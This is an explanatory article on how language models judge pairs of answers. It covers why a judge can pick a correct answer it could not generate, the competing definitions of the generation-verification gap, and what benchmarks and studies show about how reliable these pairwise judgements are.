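# Choosing between two answers: why language models can pick a correct answer they could not produce, and how reliable their pairwise judgements are

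## How a language model is asked to choose between two answers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue any text it is given. People mostly use LLMs to produce answers, but they also use them to assess answers, and a model used this way is usually called a judge. In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives a question and two answers, and returns the label of the one it picks as better. The answers may come from two different models or from two attempts by the same model, which may be the judge itself.

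A judge can sometimes pick the right candidate for a question it would have answered wrongly on its own. It can also pick the wrong candidate for a question it answers correctly when it sees no candidates, as in the following example.

### One comparison from start to finish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 judged two answers to a school mathematics question that asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The correct answer is 19, because x must lie strictly between −15 and 5, which allows the integers from −14 to 4. Candidate A answers 19 without showing any working. Candidate B works through two cases, correctly finds the range from −14 to 4, and then miscounts the integers in it as 20.

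The judge receives a single prompt, which opens with instructions to act as an impartial judge, weigh correctness and helpfulness, and solve the question itself before comparing the two answers with its own. It must also not let the order or length of the answers influence its decision. The question comes next, followed by the two answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The judge must finish with a fixed code for A, B or a tie, so that a program can read the verdict.

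GPT-4 did begin by solving the problem, but it repeated Candidate B's working, including the miscount, and got 20. It then compared the candidates' answers with this figure and chose B. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question without the candidates' answers, it split the range differently, counted 10 integers from −5 to 4 and 9 from −14 to −6, and answered 19.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the candidate answers can mislead the judge's reasoning even with a prompt to work independently. They also had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, for a total of 20 judgements. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20. With an instruction to solve the question first, the number fell to 6. It fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the question in a separate session, without seeing the candidates, and the researchers added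 that solution to the judging prompt as a reference. Ten questions is a very small sample, but the results are consistent with the example.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, put the same procedure in general form. A pairwise judge takes a question x and two responses y₁ and y₂, which a template places in slots A and B. It generates a critique c and then a judgement j, which is either A or B. The letter refers to a slot, so somebody has to translate it back: if y₁ stood in slot A, the verdict "A" means y₁, and after a swap it means y₂. (The order can also change which answer the judge prefers, a problem that gets its own section.)

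Prompts differ in how much they require of the model. One prompt in *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) forbids explanations and ties and accepts only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". Another has the model write its own answer first and then choose among five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better".

### Generating, verifying and choosing

The inequality illustrates three tasks that people often confuse. In generation, the model sees only the question and has to produce the answer, 19. In verification, it sees the question and one answer, say 20, and has to decide whether that answer is correct. In discrimination, it sees the question and a set of answers, here 19 and 20, that is known to contain a correct one, and has to pick it out.

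In discrimination, exactly one of the two answers is guaranteed to be right, so a judge that spots the miscount in Candidate B can infer that A is right without checking it. Even a judge that guesses will be right half the time. In verification, a judge that finds out 20 is wrong can't infer the right answer from that.

A pairwise prompt shows the judge both answers, 19 and 20, and asks which is better or correct. A pointwise prompt shows one answer and asks for a score or a right/wrong verdict, and whoever runs the judge then compares the results. Zheng and colleagues, whose pointwise prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10, note that such ratings may miss subtle differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Pointwise judging needs fewer prompts when there are many candidates. Judging 100 answers takes 100 prompts, while comparing every pair takes 4,950.

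In a pairwise comparison, a model can pick the correct answer only if one of the two candidates is correct, and the format does not ensure that. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a bookshop bill comes to $280, but one candidate answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly computed the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but wrote that they add up to $295 and declared the second candidate accurate. Both candidates were wrong, so the right verdict on correctness was a tie. GPT-4 gave the correct answer, $280, when asked the question separately.

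### What the choices are for

One use of pairwise comparison is to rank models. No program can check the answers to open-ended requests, and human evaluation is slow and expensive. Developers therefore have a language model judge two models' answers to many questions, and they count how often each model wins.

Another is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the original model then learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The second model is a reward model. It differs from the judges described so far in that it returns a bare number r for each answer and writes no critique. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the standard link between the numbers and the human choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

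P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The probability that one answer is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people chose get high probabilities. A reward model therefore learns from pairs of answers but scores each one separately. A judge that writes out its verdict can also supply the training signal.

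The third use is selection, in which the system samples many answers to one question and a judge picks the one to return. For example, Singh and Li (2026), in *V1*, have a model compare its own solutions to programming and mathematics problems in a kind of tournament. They also train a single model both to generate solutions and to judge them in pairs.

Two quantities mark out what selection can achieve. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts is. If a model solves a given question with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

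pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

so a question with p = 0.2 has a pass@10 of about 89%. The formula holds for one question at a time, and applying it to an average over a test can mislead badly. Suppose that a model solves half the questions in a test with probability 0.4 and the other half never. Its pass@1 is again 20%, but its pass@10 is just under 50%, because no amount of sampling helps with the second half.

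*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that putting a pass@1 measured from a limited number of samples into the formula above consistently underestimates pass@N. The standard remedy is to generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k of the n attempts, drawn without replacement, include at least one correct attempt: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, this gives a pass@5 of 78%, compared with 67% from the simpler formula.

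A selector that picks at random achieves pass@1 on average, and a perfect one achieves pass@N. The selection gap is the difference between pass@N and the accuracy of the answers actually selected, so it measures the accuracy lost to the judge's mistakes.

### From trained verifiers to general-purpose judges

Selection by a model became prominent with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI group collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They trained a version of GPT-3 on the problems, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a separate model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, the GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions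 and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. In the terms above, this is pointwise judging used for selection.

The gain was about the same as from using a model 30 times larger. Cobbe and colleagues credited it partly to having many solutions to choose from and partly to verification being "a simpler task than generation in general". They did not test the second claim directly, and some of their results complicate it. The verifier did not help when training data were scarce. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly. With the smaller of their two main models, performance rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to longer searches eventually turning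 up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Cobbe's verifier worked on one kind of problem and needed labelled solutions to train on. Two years later, Zheng and colleagues studied general-purpose chat models, such as GPT-4, as judges, and told them in the prompt what to assess. These judges needed no labelled solutions and could assess answers to almost any request, including requests with no correct answer, which raised the question of what to check their verdicts against.

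### Correct answers and preferred answers

Answers to the inequality can be checked against an answer key, but a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the tasks Zheng and colleagues set, can only be judged by what people prefer. Benchmarks for judges use answer keys, human preferences, or a mixture of the two.

MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, uses human preferences. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly among eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, casting about 3,000 votes.

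Preference is an imprecise standard because even experts disagree about which answer is better. Leaving ties aside, pairs of these experts agreed on 81% of their votes, while GPT-4 agreed with an expert on 85%. This doesn't make GPT-4 a better judge than the experts, because a judge that reliably sides with the majority will agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other. For example, if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

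Tan and colleagues object to using human preference as a standard for hard questions. They think a judge should consider first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, the judge should prefer the wrong answer "Barcelona" to "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. People without the time or expertise to check a proof may well put style before correctness and vote for the longer or more plausible answer.

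Their benchmark, JudgeBench, therefore uses correctness. It consists of 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same hard question: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Both answers come from GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, so a judge can't go by differences in style between two models. The correct and incorrect answers also have almost the same average length. The judge sees every pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that tossed a coin each time would score about 25%.

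Tan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This design assumes that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, mixes the two standards. Each of its 2,985 items is a prompt with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. In the reasoning part, which makes up nearly half, the rejected answer contains a bug or a mathematical error. Elsewhere it may be a weaker chat reply or a harmful response to a request the model should have refused. The benchmark was meant for reward models, which score each answer separately and are marked correct when the chosen one scores higher, but researchers also give its pairs to judges that write out a verdict. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly sets one right answer against three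 wrong ones, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

A judge's performance on one standard is a poor predictor of its performance on the other. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on all three benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but close to last on JudgeBench, while MiniMax's M2.7 was in the bottom third on MT-Bench but fifth on JudgeBench. MT-Bench scores are close together, so small differences move a judge several places. JudgeBench scores are spread widely, so Llama's low rank there does reflect poor performance on correctness.

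Newer judges can show the opposite pattern. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3 scores at least 80% on JudgeBench and at most 63% on Arena-Expert, a benchmark of human preference votes. Some of that difference probably comes from disagreement among the voters, which no judge could predict.

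## Why picking the right answer can be easier than producing it

A model choosing between two answers may have less work to do than one solving the problem, and fewer answers to consider. It may recognise a fact that it can't recall. Its training may also have taught it to tell right answers from wrong ones without teaching it to produce the right ones. Any of these can help a model pick a correct answer it would not have given, but each stops helping under different conditions.

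### Checking can take less work than searching

Suppose the task is to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller numbers. The obvious method is to divide it by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, gives 8,051 = 83 × 97. Someone who is given 83 and 97 can check them with a single multiplication.

Choosing can take even less work. If a judge is asked whether 83 × 97 or 79 × 103 equals 8,051, and is told that one of them does, it needs only the last digits. The first product ends in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, and the second ends in 7, because 9 × 3 = 27, so the second is wrong. This shortcut depends on the wrong candidate. The product 73 × 107 is 7,811, which also ends in 1, so the judge would have to do more of the multiplication to rule it out.

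For larger numbers, finding the factors takes far more computation than checking them. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) mentions a 270-digit number that an Anthropic engineer helped factor in September 2026, using the company's model Claude to coordinate computing capacity. An ordinary computer can multiply the factors together in a tiny fraction of a second. But the right trick can also make a search short. Since 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², it equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), so its factors are 83 and 97.

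The general question behind such examples, known as P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) describes P versus NP as a major unsolved question. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about unpublished AI results in late November, but no solution was public.

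Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. That would mean that some problems with easily checked solutions have no method that is fast in every case, but not that any particular question, or the average test question, is harder to answer than to check. Even then, factoring could still turn out to have a fast method. If the answer is yes, checking could still be quicker, because a method can be fast in this sense and still take much longer than a check. Neither answer guarantees that a language model will check properly. In the inequality example, GPT-4 repeated a candidate's miscount.

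*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument that is closer to how language models work and doesn't depend on P versus NP. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that produce each token (a word or part of a word) by running their input once through a fixed number of layers. Feng and colleagues treat reasoning as finding a route through a network of statements, where each link is a valid inference. To check a proposed route, a model has to confirm that every link exists. It can check all the links at once, so a fixed number of layers is enough for a route of any length. To find a route, it has to discover which steps lead to the goal, and most complexity theorists believe that a fixed number of layers can't do this for every network of statements.

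The argument applies to a single run through the layers. A model that writes out its reasoning makes one run for every token, so it can build a solution step by step. The argument also assumes that the candidate answer includes its steps. Candidate A in the inequality example gave only the answer 19, so GPT-4 had no steps to check and had to solve the problem itself.

### Two candidates leave out most of the wrong answers

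Having two answers to choose between can also help a model even if it checks neither. Suppose it gives a wrong answer, W1, with probability 0.40, the correct answer with probability 0.15, and another wrong answer, W2, with probability 0.02. Many other wrong answers share the remaining 0.43. The model is most likely to answer W1.

Now suppose that it has to choose between the correct answer and W2, and that its relative preferences stay the same. It picks the correct answer with probability 0.15/(0.15 + 0.02), or about 88%. If the alternative is W1, the probability is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.40), or about 27%. The model knows exactly as much in both cases, and only the wrong candidate has changed. (This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the logarithm of each answer's probability as its score.)

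When a model chooses between its own attempts, the wrong answers it sees most often are its most common mistakes. If this model makes two independent attempts and exactly one is correct, the other is W1 in 47% of cases. If the remaining 0.43 of probability is split evenly among 43 wrong answers, the model picks the correct attempt from such pairs about 62% of the time on average. A coin toss would achieve 50%, and the other 12 points or so come from pairs in which the wrong answer is one the model rarely gives. Most pairs contain no correct answer, so choosing between two attempts raises the model's overall accuracy only from 15% to 18%.

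More attempts don't solve the problem. If the model always chose the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability, it would pick W1 whenever W1 was among the candidates, which happens more than 99% of the time with ten attempts.

Real judges may not keep the same relative preferences, since they see both candidates and may reason about them. But some experiments use almost exactly this rule. Feng and colleagues had small models generate several answers to mathematics questions, then ranked the answers by the probability that a model assigned to their text. In most cases, the generator's results improved most when a different model supplied the probabilities, possibly because another model is less likely to favour the same W1.

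Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) also note in *The Future of Facts* that a verdict can be a single word, while an answer may need a long series of correct choices. For example, a model that has a 95% chance of getting each of ten steps right gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Davidson and colleagues' experiments are about facts, which have to be remembered rather than worked out. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still recognise "Canberra" as the answer, and psychologists have long treated recall and recognition as partly separate abilities.

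This is hard to study in a language model because researchers rarely know how often its training text stated a given fact. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by using 150 invented facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine, politics and religion. One is that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The researchers prepared ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight models on them, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

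The training text contained only statements. During training, the researchers repeatedly asked each model to name the cure and, separately, whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They asked the second question in two ways, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a model that always answered yes would score 50%.

In the first phase, while the models were learning the facts, they consistently became able to verify them before they could generate them. For part of the training, a model could verify facts well above chance but generate almost none of them. This gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in the larger models, although the small Phi-4 model still had one at the end. Developers can't detect the gap from the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, because the loss could fall steadily throughout.

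In the second phase, the researchers trained the models further on about 1,000 unrelated sentences stating real facts. The models quickly lost the ability to generate the invented facts. Their accuracy at verifying the invented facts declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and those that had trained on these facts for longer.

The third phase tested what happens when a fact changes. The researchers took models that had learned the original facts and trained them on the same sentences with every answer replaced by a new one. The models soon generated the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. Accepting both is understandable, because no training sentence had said that the old answer was now wrong. The researchers did not ask the models to choose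 between the two answers, but a model that accepts each one separately has no obvious basis for choosing.

The wrong statements in these tests were fairly easy to reject. For instance, the researchers checked whether the models would also accept Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria, which they could rule out from what they already knew about malaria. The results show that models recognise a familiar pairing early in training, but not that a model at that stage could choose the right cure from two invented ones.

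### Facts in commercial models

Davidson and colleagues also tested three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3. They couldn't control what these models had learned, so they used facts from 2002 to 2024 that the web covers to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning lottery numbers. When coverage was too sparse, the models could neither generate nor verify the facts. With more coverage, they could verify many facts that they couldn't generate, and with still more they could do both. They could do both for earlier years of the share index than of basketball scores, and never fully managed it for the lottery numbers.

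For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose it has to choose between a right score and a wrong one for the same game. If its verdicts on the two are independent, it would accept only the right score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. If a coin toss settled the remaining cases, where it accepts both or neither, it would choose correctly 84% of the time.

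A model that recalled half the scores and guessed on the rest would verify 75% correctly, because half of its guesses would be right. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better, at 84%, perhaps because a rough memory of a game is enough to reject a score that is several points off. But the advantage almost disappears when averaged over all three kinds of event. The last column below shows the score a model would get by guessing whenever it could not generate the fact, which is the share of facts it generated plus half the share it did not.

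| Model (low reasoning effort) | Generation | Verification | Expected from recall plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

These averages are therefore poor evidence that the models recognise facts they can't recall. The clearest example is GPT-5.4 nano, which verifies answers less accurately than guessing would. It still has the largest gap of the six models if we subtract generation scores from verification scores, as Davidson and colleagues do in one of their measures. The evidence for a real difference comes from the invented facts and from events with moderate coverage, such as the 2013 games.

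More reasoning did not help the models recall facts. A basketball score can't be worked out step by step, as the factors of 8,051 can. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed generation accuracy in any of the six models. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 accepted 90% of the correct statements, up from 82%, but rejected 61% of the wrong ones, down from 64%.

The researchers also looked for the multi-verse state in these models by asking whether a given song had held a given rank in a given week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US chart of popular songs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at ruling out wrong answers that were true at another time. They rejected a wrong song less often if it had held that rank a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

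### Learning to tell answers apart without learning to produce them

A training method can reward a model for ranking answers correctly while hardly changing what it generates. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show how this can happen when the same model has both roles. An implicit reward model is a language model whose own probabilities serve as scores. The score of an answer y to a question x is

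r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model generates y, π₀(y|x) is the probability before this training began, and β is a positive constant. The score therefore depends on how much the probability of an answer has changed, not on how high it is. In the earlier example, suppose that training raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.15 to 0.20 and lowers that of W1 from 0.40 to 0.38. The correct answer now gets the higher score, although the model still generates W1 almost twice as often.

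Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every correct answer must score at least δ higher than every incorrect one, a model can meet that requirement while its chance of generating a correct answer is at most exp(δ/β) times its original value. When δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of generating a correct answer could rank every pair correctly and still have a chance below three in a billion.

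One can construct such a model by multiplying the probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β) and then scaling all the probabilities down so that they add up to 1. The scaling lowers every score by the same amount, so the correct answers stay exactly δ ahead. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that ordinary training will find it.

Razin and colleagues therefore tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point exactly once and return to the start. Unless P = NP, no method can quickly find one in every network that has one, but checking a proposed route only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link. Each training question described a network and came with one route that was a Hamiltonian cycle and one that was not. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to score the Hamiltonian cycle higher.

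On pairs it had not seen in training, the model ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time. But when the researchers had it generate routes, it produced no correct cycles, even for the networks in its training data. A conventional reward model, built from the same language model but with a separate output for the score, ranked the correct route higher 98.0% of the time.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones without learning to produce correct ones, at least on an artificial task with a simple rule for correctness. Razin and colleagues call this verification, but it is closer to discrimination, because the model only had to rank one route above another and did not have to decide whether to accept a single route. They also found that implicit reward models rely heavily on an answer's exact wording, and often rank paraphrased or translated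 answers less accurately than conventional reward models do. A model that learns to choose well between answers worded one way can therefore choose less well when the wording changes.

### When producing an answer is the easier task

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compare generation, verification and discrimination by imagining a device that does each one perfectly and asking which devices could also do the other tasks.

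Discrimination is easier than verification in the sense that a perfect verifier can solve any discrimination task, by checking the candidates one at a time and returning the one that passes. A perfect discriminator can't replace a verifier, because it works only when at least one candidate is correct. If the only candidate factorisation of 8,051 is 79 × 103, which is wrong, the discriminator can't reject that answer.

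How generation relates to verification depends on how many answers are correct. If only one is, a perfect generator can also verify a candidate by producing the answer and comparing the two. But a perfect verifier can generate only by trying possible answers until one passes, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the length of the question.

Trial and error is much faster when many answers are correct. If A of the S possible answers are correct, finding one by picking at random and verifying each pick takes S/A attempts on average. When one in ten answers is correct, that is ten attempts. Chandak and colleagues compare this to throwing darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit.

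Generation can be easier than verification when a task has many correct answers. Suppose the task is to draw two networks with different structures. Anyone can do this by giving one network more links than the other. But if someone else draws two large networks with the same number of points and links, checking whether their structures differ can take much more work. Verification can still be easy when there are many correct answers. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, but the last digit is enough to recognise one.

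Unlike the devices in this comparison, real judges make mistakes. In more than a quarter of the hypothetical disputes above, GPT-5.4 accepted both basketball scores or neither, so its verdicts gave no way to choose between them. The ordering shows when a device for one task can be used to do another, but not how accurate a given model will be at each task. But in Chandak and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, models did score much higher at discrimination than at the other two tasks.

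### Two meanings of "generation-verification gap"

Researchers use "generation-verification gap" for two nearly opposite quantities. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the accuracy gained when a verifier filters a model's answers or gives more weight to those it scores highly. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the selection gap, which is pass@N minus the accuracy of the selected answers. A large gap therefore means good verification under the first definition and poor verification under the second.

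Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@10 of 80%, and a judge selects a correct answer 65% of the time. The gap is 25 points by Song's definition (65 − 40) and 15 points by Saad-Falcon's (80 − 65). If the judge selected a correct answer 75% of the time, Song's gap would rise to 35 points and Saad-Falcon's would fall to 5.

Song's gap can also be small because the model has little room to improve. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement on each question.

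Because the gap has two definitions, reports that a method has narrowed it are easy to misread. Feng and colleagues, who use Song's definition, trained models to give more accurate single answers. This left less for selection to improve and reduced the gap by 26% to 40%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced theirs by combining many imperfect verifiers into a better selector.

From here on, "generation-verification gap" means how much better a model is at checking or choosing answers than at producing them, which is close to how Song uses the term.

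## Tests of whether models choose better than they generate

A model that produces the correct answer to 40% of questions should pick the correct answer from about 70% of pairs. It could solve each question, pick the candidate that matches its own answer, and toss a coin if neither does. If it picks correctly from only 60% of pairs, it is choosing worse than it should, even though 60% is higher than 40%. A model that knew only 20% of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest would also score 60%, because 20% + 80%/2 = 60%.

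### Two fair tests

A model that scores *a* on pairs does as well as one that knows a share 2*a* − 1 of the answers and guesses the rest. With *m* options the share is (*ma* − 1)/(*m* − 1), so 60% on four-option questions corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers. This correction is too simple because it treats knowledge as all or nothing, but it gives a baseline for comparing choosing with generating. If a model's corrected score is higher than its generation score, seeing the candidates has helped it.

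Davidson and colleagues instead correct for guessing by subtracting the score of a model that always gives the more common verdict. If 90% of the statements are true, a model that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so only the points above 90 count. If half are true, a score of 60% becomes 10 points. The maximum is then 50, so the result is not comparable with a generation score, which can reach 100.

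In another test, the model answers a question several times and then chooses among its own attempts. This test needs no correction because choosing at random would give the same accuracy as a single attempt (pass@1), so any improvement must come from choosing well. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability 0.4. Two attempts are both correct in 16% of cases, and exactly one is correct in 48%. If the model picks the correct attempt in three quarters of these mixed pairs, its accuracy is 16% + 0.75 × 48% = 52%.

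Asking a model to choose between supplied answers tests whether it recognises correct answers that it may never produce itself. If it chooses among its own attempts instead, the test measures whether it can improve its results without outside help, which is impossible when every attempt is wrong. The same model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Early negative results

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as dialogue, reading comprehension and summarising. For each task, the model wrote a response, which crowd workers judged as correct or not, and separately tried to pick the reference response from a set of candidates. The researchers predicted that models would match or beat people at writing responses but do worse than people at picking them. This held for at least one model on 10 datasets,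 and for both on 7.

The results depended heavily on how obviously wrong the other candidates were. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of an article and the other summaries were on unrelated topics, it was right every time. When the other summaries were wrong in subtle ways, it was right 19% of the time, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. People's accuracy stayed high.

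The comparison with people is fair, because both chose from the same candidates and guessing helps both equally. But it doesn't show that models choose worse than they generate, because a model can choose worse than people and still choose better than it generates. Also, any acceptable summary counted as a success in the first version, while only the reference counted in the second.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, ran the test on models' own attempts. They had 14 models answer the GSM8K word problems, trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and the MT-Bench questions. Each model generated several answers to each question, then saw them all in one prompt and picked the one it judged best. The table gives the percentage correct for an answer picked at random and for the answer the model chose.

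| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.2 → 92.8 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 56.2 → 55.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |

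In 54 of 56 experiments, Jiang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that models chose answers better than they generated them. The two exceptions were Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA. With the Llama 2 chat models, adding more worked examples or written reasoning to the prompt made little difference.

This is good evidence that models of that generation gained little from choosing among their own answers, but not that they gained nothing. Llama 2 70B's 2.2-point gain on GSM8K was not statistically significant but could still be real, and the strongest models improved slightly on nearly every task. The sampling method also favoured the most probable answers, which leaves fewer sets containing both right and wrong answers.

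The researchers then made the wrong candidates easier to reject. For TriviaQA, they replaced each wrong answer with the correct answer to some other question. For GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. Choosing became more accurate on both datasets, and much more accurate than generating on TriviaQA. So the models could reject these easier wrong answers, but not the ones they had generated themselves.

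### Do models recognise more facts than they can recall?

Song and colleagues also used models' own attempts, and found almost no gain from checking facts. They had Qwen 2 models of four sizes generate 128 answers to each of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and rate every answer. The largest model was right 41% of the time. Keeping only the answers a model rated highly raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size. They had expected this, reasoning that checking adds almost nothing because a model either has learned a fact or hasn't.

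Davidson and colleagues reply that the gap exists only at a certain stage of learning. Their models learned to verify invented facts before they could generate them. They argue that a benchmark may miss the gap in a finished model because the model has already seen the facts often enough to do both.

That can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest Qwen 2 model got most of the questions wrong. The reply also requires that the model could not verify most of the facts it failed to generate. This is possible, but neither group measured it for these questions.

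The studies probably also disagree because they used different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, while Song and colleagues used the models' own, which a model already rates as plausible. Jiang's TriviaQA experiment supports this explanation, because changing only the wrong candidates made the advantage appear.

### Newer evidence from proofs and historical writing

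In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs for 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these proofs, and found 58% of the steps correct. Each model then judged the steps of its own proofs. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model judged correctly was larger than the share it had written correctly.

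This comparison proves little by itself. A model that accepts every step gets the same score for judging as for writing. If only 30% of the steps in a proof are correct, a model that rejects them all scores 70%, and guessing at random scores about 50%. The marking rules also help the judge, because a step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. A judge that finds one mistake can therefore correctly reject many later steps without examining them closely.

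The same benchmark also allows a fairer comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 fully correct proofs out of 72. When it judged whole proofs by all three models, its balanced accuracy was 78%, which is the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. A model that judged 4 in 72 proofs reliably and guessed on the rest would score about 53%.

This looks like a real advantage for verification, although some of it may come from cruder cues. Almost all of Claude's own proofs were flawed, so a judge could beat chance just by recognising weaker-looking work. A judge that rejected a flawed proof was also counted as successful even if it objected to the wrong step.

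*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer questions as a particular kind of writer from 1831 to 1930 would have. One question was how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have described the British politician Thomas Macaulay's role in introducing Western education to India. The reference answers came from texts of the period.

The researchers took each model's answers that scored below 0.5 out of 1 and had the same model choose between each one and the reference answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, chose the reference 71% to 84% of the time, or 42% to 68% after correcting for guessing.

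These scores are well above chance, but the researchers chose the questions because the model had failed them, so its generation score on them was bound to be low. The model might have answered some of them well on a second attempt, and the 42% to 68% should be compared with that second-attempt success rate. The selection also left out the model's better answers, which would have been harder to tell apart from the reference.

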